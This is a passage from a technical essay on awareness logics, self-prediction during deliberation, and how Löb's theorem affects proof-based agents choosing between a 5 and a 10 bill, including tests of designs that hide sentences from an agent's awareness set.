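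Kubono and Tojo avoid this by treating two worlds as the same for an agent if they differ only in basic sentences of which it is unaware. Their model has three worlds. In the actual world, everything in the proof is true, and the second world differs only in that the two angles do not add up to 60 degrees. The student who is unaware of that premise cannot tell them apart. In the second world, her information would also leave open a third, in which the angle in the question is not 30 degrees. To explicitly know a statement, an agent must be aware of it, and the statement must be true in every world the agent can reach through a chain of such steps. The student can reach the third world, so she does not explicitly know the answer. An agent that is aware of every basic sentence explicitly knows the same things under either definition.

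This solves the exam question problem but not Giordani's. In Kubono and Tojo's logic, an agent that explicitly knows some premises still explicitly knows every logical consequence of them that it is aware of. Kubono and Tojo say they do not try to model someone who knows the rules of chess but misses a checkmate.

We could also avoid Giordani's objection by using Halpern and Rêgo's computational reading, on which an agent is aware of a theorem only if the agent can work out in time that the theorem is true. The person looking for a proof would then not be aware of the theorem. But this reading doesn't allow an agent to be aware of a statement it considers and cannot decide, as Zoe does with d.

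### Unawareness in state spaces

Economists became interested in unawareness partly because people cannot write contracts about possibilities they have not foreseen. They usually describe what an agent knows using sets of states instead of formulas. An event is a set of states, and K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that event E has occurred.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, asked whether such a model can include an unaware agent. They write U(E) for the states in which the agent is unaware of E, and impose three conditions:

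- Plausibility: an agent that is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
- KU introspection: an agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event.
- AU introspection: an agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

They illustrate plausibility with someone having a house built who does not foresee that city regulations might rule out the planned driveway. This person doesn't know that the regulations rule it out, and it would be absurd to add that the person knows they don't know this.

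Suppose the agent always knows the event S that contains every state, as it does in the usual models. Then it is never unaware of anything:

1. Every state in U(E) is in U(U(E)), by AU introspection.
2. Every state in U(U(E)) is one where the agent does not know that it does not know U(E), by plausibility.
3. The agent never knows U(E), by KU introspection, so "the agent does not know U(E)" is true in every state and is the event S.
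4. So in every state in U(E), the agent does not know S.
5. The agent always knows S, so there are no states in U(E).

The result is hardly better if the agent does not always know S but does know whatever its knowledge implies. If it knows anything, it then knows S, so by line 4 an agent that is unaware of something knows nothing.

Dekel and colleagues use Sherlock Holmes's companion Watson to show how a model can appear to capture unawareness. A dog barks if a person breaks in, and a cat howls if a dog does. If Watson hears either noise, he knows who the intruder is. If he hears neither, he does not realise that the silence is informative, and he still thinks there might have been a human intruder, a dog or no intruder. On a quiet night, he therefore does not know that a person broke in, and does not know that he does not know it, so he seems unaware of a human intruder. But if we define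 unawareness as not knowing, not knowing that one does not know, and so on at every level, Watson is aware of the event that he is unaware of a human intruder, which violates AU introspection.

A second theorem in the paper does not assume that the agent always knows S. It assumes weak necessitation instead, meaning that an agent aware of a statement knows some logical truth about it, such as that the statement implies itself. The theorem also depends on two features of standard models: all states are real possibilities, and whether an agent knows a fact depends only on which states make it true. Awareness logic keeps the first feature but not the second. "Hen or no hen" and "dog or no dog" are both true in every state, but an agent can be aware of one and not the other.

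*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes Dekel and colleagues' conclusion. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard state spaces can model at least two of them. The derivation above is still valid, so any such model has to give up one of the derivation's assumptions.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) replaces the single state space with a lattice of spaces, ordered from the poorest vocabulary to the richest. If the only facts to describe are whether there is a hen and whether there is a dog, the lattice has four spaces. The richest has four states, which describe both animals. Two others have two states each, and one describes only the hen while the other describes only the dog. The poorest has a single state, which describes neither. Projections map states in richer spaces to states in poorer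 ones by deleting vocabulary, so "hen, no dog" projects to "hen" in the space about hens.

The states an agent considers possible can belong to a space with a poorer vocabulary than that of the state the agent is in. Suppose there is a hen and no dog, and Zoe has never thought about dogs. The only state she considers possible is "hen", in the space that describes only hens. She knows there is a hen because this state belongs to the event that there is one. She is unaware of dogs because that space has no vocabulary for them.

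The event that there is a dog contains three of the nine states, and so does its negation. The other three belong to neither, because they cannot express anything about dogs. The derivation of the impossibility result therefore fails at line 3, because "the agent does not know U(E)" now contains only the states in spaces that can express E. Knowing that event is the same as being aware of E in this framework, so the last lines show only that an agent unaware of E is unaware of E.

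The basic lattice model has no implicit belief or knowledge. In Belardinelli and Schipper's dinner conversation, the economist explains that we can test for explicit knowledge because it affects what people choose, but that we could test for implicit knowledge only by asking about it, which would make it explicit. The economist also complains that Fagin and Halpern's models are for the modeller, and that an agent could use one to analyse its own situation only if it were aware of everything. In the lattice, a poorer space can serve as the agent's own model. Belardinelli and Schipper add implicit knowledge to the lattice and construct versions of Fagin and Halpern's models for agents with smaller vocabularies. They show how to translate each kind of model into the other so that formulas about awareness and both kinds of knowledge remain true.

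The lattice is built from vocabularies, so its awareness is atom-generated, and an agent that can express p can express "not p". A variant, *Unawareness of Theorems*, comes closer to describing an agent that searches for proofs. It also uses several state spaces, but its agents are unaware of theorems and otherwise rational.

### Knowing that something is missing

A doctor may know that a specialist is aware of treatments that she herself has not thought of. With atom-generated awareness, she cannot explicitly know that she is unaware of a particular treatment, q, because explicit knowledge would require her to be aware of the formula "not Aq", and therefore of q.

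Halpern and Rêgo add variables that range over formulas, so the doctor can know that she is unaware of some formula without knowing which one. In their example, an investor and a broker are both aware that the NASDAQ index is more likely to rise than fall tomorrow, but only the broker is aware that Amazon will announce a huge increase in earnings. The investor's awareness set also contains "there is something of which the broker is aware and I am not". This is true, so the investor explicitly knows it, even though the set contains no formula about Amazon.

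To avoid circular definitions, the variables range only over formulas that contain no variables. Otherwise the truth of "every formula is true" would depend on its own truth. Because of the additional expressive power, no program can decide for every formula whether it is true in every model, although a program can list the formulas that are.

Atom-generated awareness fits less well here. "There is something of which I am not aware" contains no basic sentences, so every agent would be aware of it, however small the agent's vocabulary. Halpern and Rêgo find this unreasonable for many applications and suggest a weaker condition.

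Halpern and Rêgo later found a more serious problem, which they describe in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009). If an agent knows what it is aware of, its awareness set is the same in every world it considers possible. The full language is also the same in every world. So "I am aware of everything" is true in all the worlds the agent considers possible or in none of them, and the agent cannot be uncertain about it. They solve this by giving each world its own language, an idea they take from the economists Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini. An agent aware only of hens can then consider possible both a world whose language includes only hens and one whose language also includes dogs. Without the variables, the new logic's knowledge operator has exactly the same axioms as the one in the lattice models.

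This is useful for an agent meant to lack certain thoughts about itself, since the agent could know that it is leaving something out without considering what.

Naumov and Pavlova (2025), in *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness*, use "awareness" differently. In their logic, an agent is aware of other agents, not of formulas, and this awareness is a form of knowledge. They distinguish two forms with a story about Ann, who has ordered a self-driving car and is leaving a museum. She sees a car outside but doesn't know that it is an unmarked police vehicle, so she is aware of it as an object (*de re*) but not as a police vehicle. The car she ordered is out of sight around the corner, but she has received a message that it has arrived, so she is aware that there is such a car nearby (*de dicto*).

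The distinction could help describe a program that can inspect code without recognising the code as its own. But the logic does not limit which statements an agent considers. Its axioms for knowledge include closure under implication, and its rules make every agent know every theorem about itself, so the agents are logically omniscient.

### Awareness and impossible worlds

Another way to avoid omniscience is to include worlds where logic fails among those the agent has not ruled out. At such an impossible world, a logical truth may be false, or p and "not p" may both be true. The model lists the formulas that are true at each impossible world. The agent still believes exactly the formulas that are true in every world it has not ruled out, so it does not believe a logical truth that is false in even one of them.

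Halpern and Pucella report that awareness and impossible worlds can represent exactly the same sets of beliefs, a result they credit to Heinrich Wansing and to a later textbook. For any finite list of formulas, both approaches can model an agent that explicitly believes exactly the formulas on the list. In the awareness approach, the agent rules out every world, so it implicitly believes everything, and its awareness set is the list. In the impossible-worlds approach, the agent rules out every world except one impossible world, in which exactly the formulas on the list are true.

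The equivalence depends on this artificial construction, in which the first agent implicitly believes contradictions. If we require at least one logically possible world to be open, both approaches rule out explicitly believing a contradiction, but they are no longer equivalent. Suppose an agent believes that it believes p. In the impossible-worlds approach, "the agent believes p" is then true at an open possible world, so p is true at every open world and the agent does believe p. In the awareness approach, the agent's awareness set at the actual world may contain Xp but not p, while its set at each open world contains p. The agent can then explicitly believe that it explicitly believes p without explicitly believing p.

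This particular difference disappears if the awareness set is closed under subformulas, or if it is the same at the open worlds as at the actual one. Halpern and Pucella also prove that the same axioms describe both approaches when every world is open, in which case the agent believes only truths.

The approaches also differ in how they treat probability. In an awareness model, the probability of a formula is the total probability of the open worlds in which it is true. Logically equivalent formulas are true in the same worlds, so they have equal probabilities whatever the agent is aware of. An awareness model therefore cannot represent an agent that gives different probabilities to two statements because it has not noticed that they are equivalent. A model with impossible worlds can, but its probabilities can also break the usual rules. For example, if worlds in which both p and "not p"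 are true have positive probability, the probabilities of the two statements can add up to more than 1. Halpern and Pucella show that the only general restriction left on the probability of a single formula is that it lies between 0 and 1.

An agent that works only with proofs does not need probabilities, so it can do without impossible worlds. Fagin and Halpern's logic is the better starting point for such an agent because the awareness set shows directly which statements we have withheld. The logic also covers many of the alternatives. The lattice models correspond to a special case of it, and *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness* (Lorini and Song, 2022) shows how to translate into it a logic in which an agent's stored beliefs determine its awareness. Atom-generated sets would severely restrict an agent facing the two bills, because if it could consider taking the 10, it would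 also have to consider not taking it.

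## Stating what it is to be uncertain about one's own action

An agent can consider the sentence "not a10" without believing it. There are several ways of not believing it, and only one of them is being uncertain about which bill one will take. A design that aims at uncertainty could produce one of the others by mistake.

### Three ways of not believing "not a10"

With B for implicit belief, A for awareness and X for explicit belief, the possibilities are:

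- Unawareness: the agent has never considered the sentence. A(not a10) is false, so X(not a10) is false too, whatever the agent's information implies.
- Uncertainty: the agent considers both answers, and its information leaves both open. A(a10) and A(not a10) are true, while B(a10) and B(not a10) are false. The agent takes the 10 in some open worlds and leaves it in others.
- Unfinished reasoning: the agent considers the sentence, and its information implies it, but the agent hasn't worked this out yet. B(not a10) is true, and X(not a10) ought to be false.

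Fagin and Halpern's definition cannot represent unfinished reasoning, as Giordani complained. Halpern and Rêgo's computational reading would keep A(not a10) false until the agent has worked out the answer, but the same formulas would also describe an agent that has never thought about the question. The two agents differ in what they will do next, which a model of a single moment doesn't show.

Unawareness is a poor substitute for uncertainty, because an agent that has never considered the 10 has no doubts about it and will take the 5 as the only option it knows. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, assumes that an agent can weigh all its options, but notes that this assumption may fail for a chess player who overlooks a move. To compare the bills, the agent must at least consider what taking each one leads to.

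We can therefore call an action an open option if the agent is aware of it and explicitly believes neither that it will take it nor that it won't. For the 10, this means that A(a10) is true and that X(a10) and X(not a10) are both false. An uncertain agent meets this condition, but so does an agent that implicitly believes "not a10" and has only a10, not its negation, in its awareness set.

A program that knows its own code cannot easily have two open options. Its implicit beliefs include whatever arithmetic and its code imply about its output. So if it will return 5, B(a5) is true, and if it is also aware of a5, returning 5 is not an open option. If it will return 10, the same argument applies to a10. Both options can be open only if the program's information leaves out something that settles its action, or if explicit belief requires more than implicit belief and awareness.

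### Reasoning that has not finished

People often don't know what they will do until they have thought about it, but unfinished reasoning may not be enough to make an agent uncertain about its own action. *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) gives the example of a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. She found new evidence at lunch and is now thinking it over. Her belief is suspended until she finishes, so it would be misleading to report that she is still 75% confident, but she has no new figure yet.

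For a proof-based agent such as A, this protection ends when the search reaches the wrong proof.

Learning the result early is sometimes harmless. Gaifman imagines someone with settled preferences and estimates who only has to calculate which option is best. A friend who calculates faster says, "I know you'll choose A", and the person chooses A without finishing the calculation. Gaifman sees nothing incoherent in this, because the person is using the friend as a calculator. The preferences and estimates had already determined the answer, independently of what the friend said. Agent A also learns the result of its own computation from a proof of a5, but that result depends on the proof. If there were no proof that taking the 5 is better, the agent would take the 10.

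### The betting argument

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can predict its own choice while making it. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that an agent cannot assign probabilities to the actions it is choosing between, and Isaac Levi later summed up this view as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis, that the agent gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that it gives them no probabilities at all.

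In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) replies that the weak thesis should concern certainty, because an event can have probability 0 and still be possible. The agent may be certain that it will choose exactly one of its options, but its full beliefs must not rule out any of them. If we read full belief as implicit belief, B(a5 or a10) can be true, but B(not a5) and B(not a10) must be false. This version applies to proof-based agents, which have no probabilities but treat what they prove as certain. An agent that implicitly believes "not a10" violates this version even if that belief is hidden from it.

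The main argument for the strong thesis assumes that we can measure a belief by the bets a person accepts. If you would pay at most 45 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, your probability for rain is 0.45. Suppose someone sells the agent a ticket that pays out if the agent takes the 5. Without a ticket, the agent's best choice is worth 10.

| Price of ticket | Payout if the agent takes the 5 | Price divided by payout | Value of the 5 plus the ticket | Does the agent buy it? |
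|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.14 | 11 | yes |
| 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 9 | no |
| 100 | 106 | 0.94 | 11 | yes |

An agent willing to pay 94 cents per dollar of payout should also be willing to pay 20 cents, but this one isn't. As Rabinowicz explains Spohn's argument, the agent considers only the net gain from the ticket, because it can make sure that it wins. Its bets therefore don't reveal any probability that it will take the 5.

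Levi's version uses a bet on the better option. For any price below the payout, taking the 10 with a ticket on the 10 is better than taking the 10 without one. The agent should therefore pay up to the full payout, which would make its probability for a10 equal to 1. Levi argues that this amounts to certainty. But then, by the weak thesis, the 5 is not available, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. He avoids this by denying that a deliberating agent has probabilities for its options that it can use to calculate expected values. He claims only that such probabilities would be useless for deliberation, not that having them is incoherent.

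Rabinowicz objects that someone may be willing to take the 10 and buy the ticket together but not to buy the ticket on its own, since they may doubt that they will take the 10. Levi answers that the agent controls both, so an agent who chooses the package can't doubt that they will take the 10. This seems right about the case he describes, but it doesn't answer Rabinowicz's more general point that offering a bet on an action changes how likely the action is, which makes the bet a bad measure of what the agent believed beforehand. The betting argument therefore works against someone who defines belief by betting, but much less well against anyone else.

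Levi's worry about certainty also applies to an agent that never bets. Suppose the agent explicitly believes that it will take whichever bill pays more, and that the 10 pays more. These beliefs imply that it will not take the 5. If the agent is aware of this conclusion, it believes it, so taking the 5 is not an open option, and every conditional of the form "if I take the 5, then..." follows. The argument requires only that the agent be confident in its own rationality, and doesn't use Löb's theorem. Game theorists often assume that players know that all players, including themselves, are rational. Rabinowicz suggests that for single-move games it is enough for each player to believe that the others are.

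### Predictions as reasons

Gaifman argues against self-prediction without relying on bets. In his main example, Clive asks Eve for a loan, and Eve is inclined to agree. She then learns that Cassandra, who is good at predicting people, has predicted both that Clive will break his promise to repay and that Eve will lend him the money anyway. Eve averages her probabilities with Cassandra's, giving Cassandra's more weight the better Cassandra's record is.

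With a weight of 0.8 on Cassandra's opinion, lending has an expected value of −0.86 in Gaifman's example, so Eve should refuse. But refusing would make the prediction false and reduce that weight. At a weight of 0.7, lending has an expected value of 0.36, so Eve should lend. Lending would make the prediction true and raise the weight again, so whatever Eve decides, she will immediately have a reason to regret it.

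Gaifman's solution is a principle of acyclicity, under which an agent's reasons for choosing an option can refer to the options but not to the agent's own choosing of them. Eve must therefore ignore the prediction about herself, and she refuses the loan. Gaifman makes an exception for choices meant to show something to other people, as when we go to the airport so that a friend knows we came to meet her.

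He applies the same principle to Jonah, who gives advice and predicts that you will take it. Taking the advice improves Jonah's record, which makes the advice look better, so the prediction supports itself without contradiction. Agent A's mistake resembles Jonah's case more than Cassandra's, because A makes a10 → u0 true by acting on it.

The principle is hard to apply to formulas. The conditional a10 → u0 mentions an action and a payoff, and only its proof shows that it depends on the agent's choice. An awareness set contains formulas without their proofs, so it cannot include or exclude a formula based on whether the agent derives it in a good or bad way.

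### Beliefs that do no harm

Hájek (2016) argues in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that deliberating agents can have degrees of belief about their choices. Someone choosing wine is uncertain what they will order, and he considers probability our best theory of uncertainty. They can also judge that they are more likely to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and more likely to have either than a shot of petrol. He adds that it would be odd for your predictions about a stranger's decision to vanish when you discovered that the stranger was you.

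Liu and Price reply that such gaps are as ordinary as Marple's. They also give a deeper reason for the gaps, based on the philosopher Richard Moran's work. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not your mind. Similarly, if a hotel owner asks whether you will have toast and whether you expect to order toast today, the second question only makes you consider again whether to have toast. Liu and Price accept that a phone could meanwhile predict your order, but they don't count the phone as part of the agent responsible for the decision. A proof search has no such separation unless a designer adds it, because agent A looks for theorems about its own output in the same way as it would for any other program.

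A companion paper, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019), traces the idea to Frank Ramsey. Ramsey wrote in 1929 that "if I do p, q will result" can be read as the material conditional "either not-p or q". But he added that the agent is not trying to discover whether p is true, because the agent can make p true or false. On this view, the material conditional is safe to use in a decision because the agent cannot use "not-p" as a premise. An awareness logic for proof-based agents would have to exclude this premise by formal means.

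Jim Joyce, whose 2002 paper defends self-prediction against Levi, agrees that being likely to do something is never a reason to do it. He thinks agents can predict their own actions without treating the prediction as a reason, as long as an action's probability isn't used to calculate the expected value of any action. In a passage quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), he points out that the probabilities his theory uses for an action's consequences don't depend on how likely the action is. He also holds that a free agent can ignore evidence about what it is likely to do, because its beliefs about its own decisions are self-fulfilling. Liu and Price conclude that he and Levi disagree mostly about which states to call beliefs.

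*Decision and foreknowledge* (Gallow 2022) gives an example of how such a belief can be harmless. You choose between two boxes, which both contain $100 if an accurate predictor foresaw that you would take the left one, and $10 otherwise. In causal decision theory, the value of an action depends on what it would bring about. If you are 70% confident that you will take the left box, each box is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73 dollars. Your confidence changes both values equally, so it gives you no reason to prefer either box. But this calculation requires a function that maps each action to what it would bring about, and agent A has no such function. It has only material conditionals, and if it believes "not a10", it implicitly believes every conditional of the form "if a10, then ...".

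Other work also separates having a prediction from using it. Vavova, replying to Hájek, describes the disputed thesis as a claim about what it is rational to take into account. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that the use of self-predictions should be limited but not banned outright. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes someone who lets scientists implant a thought-controlling chip. The scientists say they will send the person for a walk at lunchtime, so the person predicts a walk without having decided to take one.

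Levi's view therefore suggests designing the agent to have no belief about which bill it will take, while Joyce's allows such a belief as long as the agent compares the bills using only conditionals that don't rely on it. A design based on Joyce's view needs a way to distinguish these conditionals from the spurious ones. Either restriction can be limited to the present choice, since Levi, Joyce and Ramsey all allow an agent to predict its later choices.

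### Five tests for a design

A good design should pass five tests, which apply until the agent has chosen:

1. Each action is an open option. A(a5) and A(a10) are true, and the agent explicitly believes none of a5, "not a5", a10 and "not a10".
2. The agent explicitly believes each true conditional about what an action pays. In the original universe, X(a5 → u5) and X(a10 → u10) are true.
3. No spurious conditional guides the choice. The agent may believe a10 → u0, but it must not use it to value the 10.
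4. The same design chooses well when the payoffs are swapped, so that taking the 5 pays 5 and taking the 10 pays 0.
5. The design preserves the ways in which other things depend on the agent's choice.

An agent with a harmless belief about its action fails the openness test but may still choose well, so failing that test matters less than failing the others. Passing it isn't enough to ensure a good choice, though, because an agent could leave both actions open and know nothing about what it would gain from either.

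The test for spurious conditionals looks at the agent's reasons because, as Slepnev noted, a spurious proof can sometimes lead to the right action.

Swapping the payoffs exposes designs that we have fitted to one universe. In the new universe, a10 → u0 follows directly from the code, and the agent needs it. If we had removed this formula from the awareness set, the agent would have no correct belief about what the 10 pays. A program that always takes the 10 would also fail. Agent A passes because it can prove from the code that the 5 pays more. The rule that selects which formulas the agent considers must stay the same in both universes, because a designer who adjusted it for each one would be solving the problem for the agent.

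The test of dependence comes from an objection by Hájek. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a degree of belief about where he will go, he can't have one about whether she will be worried either. Nor can he have one about what his twin will choose, if he believes the twin will choose as he does. Hájek counts this consequence against banning self-prediction, but an agent that leaves its own choice open has to accept it.

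To see why, let b10 mean that an exact copy of the agent takes the 10, and suppose the agent explicitly believes that a10 and b10 are equivalent. If it also explicitly believed b10, it would implicitly believe a10. Since it is aware of a10, it would then explicitly believe a10, and the 10 would not be open. Removing the belief in this equivalence would prevent this, but if the payoff depends on what the copy does, the agent needs that belief to work out what its own action leads to.

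Gaifman is suspicious of such reasoning about twins because he considers it circular to argue that a similar person will choose as I do because we reason alike. He also points out that we expect two identical coins to land independently. Unlike the coins, two copies of a deterministic program provably return the same output when given the same input. This is closer to a case Gaifman allows, in which known facts make it likely that the other player will do whatever I do, without any appeal to our reasons.

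## Hiding conclusions from the agent

The simplest way to apply an awareness logic to the two bills is to use Fagin and Halpern's models unchanged and leave "not a10" out of the agent's awareness set. The set can still contain a10 and the conditionals about what the 10 pays, because these models let us choose formulas one by one. X(not a10) is then false whatever the agent's information implies, so taking the 10 stays an open option as long as the agent doesn't believe it will do so.

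### Leaving out "not a10"

This design fails as soon as the agent's information implies that it will not take the 10. The derivation is short:

1. B(not a10). This is the supposition.
2. B(not a10 → (a10 → u0)). The formula in brackets is a truth of logic, so it is true in every open world.
3. B(a10 → u0). Implicit belief is closed under implication.
4. A(a10 → u0). The agent doesn't know in advance what the 10 pays, so to weigh it, the agent must consider each possible payoff, including 0.
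5. X(a10 → u0). This follows from lines 3 and 4.

The same argument gives X(a10 → u5) and X(a10 → u10). Together these three beliefs rule out taking the 10, so the agent has all the information in "not a10" without having the formula itself.

Lines 1 and 2 are only about implicit belief. The agent need not be aware of either premise, so hiding the conditional in line 2 as well would change nothing. More generally, Kubono and Tojo point out that in Fagin and Halpern's logic, an agent that implicitly knows p and p → q explicitly knows q as soon as it is aware of q, even if it has never considered p. Here p is "not a10" and q is the worthless conditional. They conclude that we cannot always obtain explicit knowledge by filtering implicit knowledge, because the filter depends only on the conclusion, not on how the agent could have reached it.

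We cannot hide "not a10" from the agent under their own definition of explicit knowledge either. Their awareness sets consist of basic sentences, so an agent that can consider a10 → u0 can also consider a10 and its negation.

### Hiding the conditional itself

If the agent believes every sentence that follows from its information and is in its awareness set, we could try removing the harmful conclusion from the set. For agent A, that conclusion is the sentence s, "(a5 → u5) and (a10 → u0)", because proving s makes A take the 5.

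To see what hiding s does, we have to build awareness into the program. Let Bp mean □p, so that the agent implicitly believes whatever its theory proves. Let the awareness set be decidable, which means that a program can determine whether any given formula belongs to it. A finite list is the simplest case. Xp then means that p is provable and is in the set. The new agent consults X where A looked for proofs:

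```
AX():
    for each sentence t of the form
        "(a5 → payoff is x) and (a10 → payoff is y)",  x and y in {0, 5, 10}:
            if X(t) and x > y:  return 5
    return 10
```

From here on, a5 and a10 are about this agent. As before, we assume that its search is unlimited, so it always gets the right answer about X(t), and that arithmetic proves only truths.

Suppose first that s is in the awareness set. The theory can prove this, so it proves that □s implies Xs. If Xs holds, the agent takes the 5, which makes s true. As in the argument for A, the theory therefore proves □s → s, and by Löb's theorem it proves s, so the agent takes the 5. Also hiding "not a10" makes no difference, because the program never uses that formula.

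Now suppose that the set contains the other eight sentences but not s. The agent can still take the 5 if it explicitly believes another sentence with x greater than y. The two such sentences, one with payoffs of 10 and 0 and one with payoffs of 10 and 5, both contain a5 → u10. Taking the 5 yields 5, so either sentence would imply "not a5". If either were provable, the agent would take the 5 even though arithmetic had proved that it does not. Arithmetic proves no falsehoods, so neither sentence is provable, and the agent takes the 10.

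Hiding s also removes the reason it was provable. The agent now takes the 10, so s is false and the theory cannot prove it. This leaves no implicit belief in s to filter out.

The agent is also uncertain about its action. The theory cannot prove a5, which is false. It cannot prove a10 either, because the agent takes the 10 only if the two remaining sentences have no proof, and a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove that anything has no proof. We can therefore put a5, a10 and their negations into the awareness set, and the agent will believe none of them. If we also include a5 → u5 and a10 → u10, the agent passes the first three of our five tests. (With a time limit, a transcript of the agent's run would prove a10, but the agent could not find it before acting.)

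### Swapping the payoffs

In the swapped universe, where the 10 pays nothing, s follows directly from the code.

The agent with s in its awareness set explicitly believes s and takes the 5. The earlier argument still holds for the agent with s hidden. The two other sentences still contain a5 → u10, and taking the 5 still yields 5, so neither sentence is provable. This agent takes the 10 and gets 0.

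| Universe | s in the awareness set | s hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Original: the 5 pays 5, the 10 pays 10 | takes the 5, gets 5 | takes the 10, gets 10 |
| Swapped: the 5 pays 5, the 10 pays 0 | takes the 5, gets 5 | takes the 10, gets 0 |

Each version of the agent takes the same bill in both universes. A program that always returns 5 and another that always returns 10 would have given the same results.

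The agent with s hidden is still uncertain about both actions in the swapped universe. It may even explicitly believe a5 → u5 and a10 → u0 separately, since an awareness set can contain two formulas without their conjunction. Demski and Garrabrant warn that making an agent uncertain about its actions does not ensure that it has reasonable expectations about the alternatives. This agent has reasonable expectations but cannot use them, because its program looks only at conjunctions.

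Hiding a single sentence is also enough only because the example has so few payoffs. Suppose the agent considers every payoff in whole cents. The sentence "(a5 → the payoff is 5.00) and (a10 → the payoff is 4.99)" then works as s did. If it is provable, the agent takes the 5, which makes the sentence true. The same is true if we replace 4.99 with any lower payoff down to 0, so we would have to hide 500 sentences. Missing even one would make the agent take the 5. We could list these sentences only because we already know that the 5 is the wrong choice.

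Using a rule to decide what to hide can work better than using a list. Suppose we hide s exactly when a10 → u10 is provable. In the original universe, a10 → u10 is provable from the code, so s is hidden and the agent takes the 10. In the swapped universe, suppose a10 → u10 were provable. Since a10 → u0 is also provable from the code, the theory would prove that the agent takes the 5. But s would be hidden, so the agent would take the 10, and arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. Therefore a10 → u10 is not provable, s stays in the set, and the agent takes the 5.

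This rule chooses well in both universes, but the awareness set contributes little to that. The rule checks whether taking the 10 can be shown to pay 10 before it lets the agent believe anything worse about that action. Benson-Tilsen's strategy of trying the highest payoff first rests on the same idea. The rule also gives up decidability, since membership in the awareness set now depends on whether something is provable.

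### Löb's theorem for explicit belief

Perhaps we can leave s visible and instead hide ψ, the self-referential sentence that the proof of Löb's theorem relies on. An agent doesn't need ψ to compare two bills, and if it were unaware of ψ, we might expect the proof to fail for its explicit beliefs.

Rewriting the proof with X in place of □ seems to confirm this. Line 15 goes from ψ to □ψ, and the corresponding step from ψ to Xψ requires awareness of ψ. We can also write a new self-referential sentence χ equivalent to "if Xχ, then s". If χ is hidden, the theory proves that Xχ is false, so χ is trivially provable and does not help prove s.

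But the same conclusion can also be reached using a fact about arithmetic called Σ-completeness, which says that whenever a program can confirm a statement by a finite calculation, the theory proves it. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) notes that necessitation, the step from a proof of p to a proof of □p, is a consequence of Σ-completeness. If an awareness set is decidable, a finite calculation settles whether p is in it, so the theory proves Ap if p is in the set and "not Ap" if p is not.

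Now let p be any formula of which the agent is aware, and suppose the theory proves Xp → p:

1. Ap. The theory proves this by checking the set.
2. Xp ↔ □p. Xp is "□p and Ap", and line 1 supplies Ap.
3. Xp → p. This is the premise.
4. □p → p. From lines 2 and 3.
5. p. From line 4, by Löb's theorem for □.
6. Xp. Necessitation gives □p, and line 2 turns it into Xp.

So Löb's theorem holds for explicit belief in any formula the agent considers. All the reasoning that involves ψ is inside line 5, which concerns provability. A formula is provable if a proof of it exists, whether or not the agent is aware of the sentences in that proof. The theorem would hold for s even if s were the only formula in the awareness set.

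The result is surprising because X can violate all three of the conditions from which Löb proved his theorem. For example, if the set contains only s, the agent can explicitly believe s without explicitly believing Xs, so positive introspection fails. The conditions are sufficient for the theorem but not necessary. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) similarly proves a version of Löb's theorem for provability predicates from conditions that include only a weakened form of positive introspection, although the theorem may then fail when stated as a formula within the theory.

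By contrast, if p is hidden, meaning it is not in the set, the theory proves "not Xp" and therefore Xp → p. This holds for any hidden p, including "0 = 1", so if Löb's theorem applied, the theory would have to prove "0 = 1".

| | p in the awareness set | p hidden |
|---|---|---|
| What the theory proves about Xp | Xp ↔ □p | not Xp |
| When the theory proves Xp → p | only when it proves p | always |
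| Does Löb's theorem hold for p? | yes | only if p is provable anyway |

*Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (Kurahashi 2019) describes a long-known case of this kind, a predicate due to Andrzej Mostowski that counts something as a proof of p only if it is not a proof of "0 ≠ 0". Arithmetic trivially proves that "0 ≠ 0" is unprovable in this sense, although it cannot prove this about ordinary provability. In our terms, the awareness set contains every formula except "0 ≠ 0". The predicate satisfies necessitation and positive introspection, so the condition it fails is distribution over implication.

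Mostowski's filter discards nothing from a consistent theory, because such a theory has no proof of "0 ≠ 0". Hiding s likewise removes nothing in the original universe, where s has no proof. In the swapped universe, s is a theorem, so hiding it removes a true conclusion.

Rosser provability is one candidate for a filter that discards only spurious conclusions. It counts a proof of p only if no proof of "not p" comes before it in a fixed ordering of proofs. For a consistent theory, it agrees with ordinary provability about every formula, so an agent that consulted it would still believe s in the swapped universe and take the 5. Kurahashi reports that no predicate of this kind satisfies both distribution and positive introspection, so the usual proof of Löb's theorem is not available in the original universe. That is not enough to make the agent take the 10 there, because s is still true exactly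 when it is provable in the new sense. Whether s is provable in that sense is Henkin's question again, and the usual proof of Löb's theorem can't be used to answer it.

An agent with s on its list should still take the 5 under a time limit, if the limit gives it enough time. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources. His proof assumed that the theory can check a proof with a second proof whose length grows only in proportion to the length of the first. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces this assumption with a weaker, provable bound that lets the second proof's length grow as a polynomial in the length of the first. Checking that s is on a short list adds little to the argument, so the argument should also apply to this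 agent.

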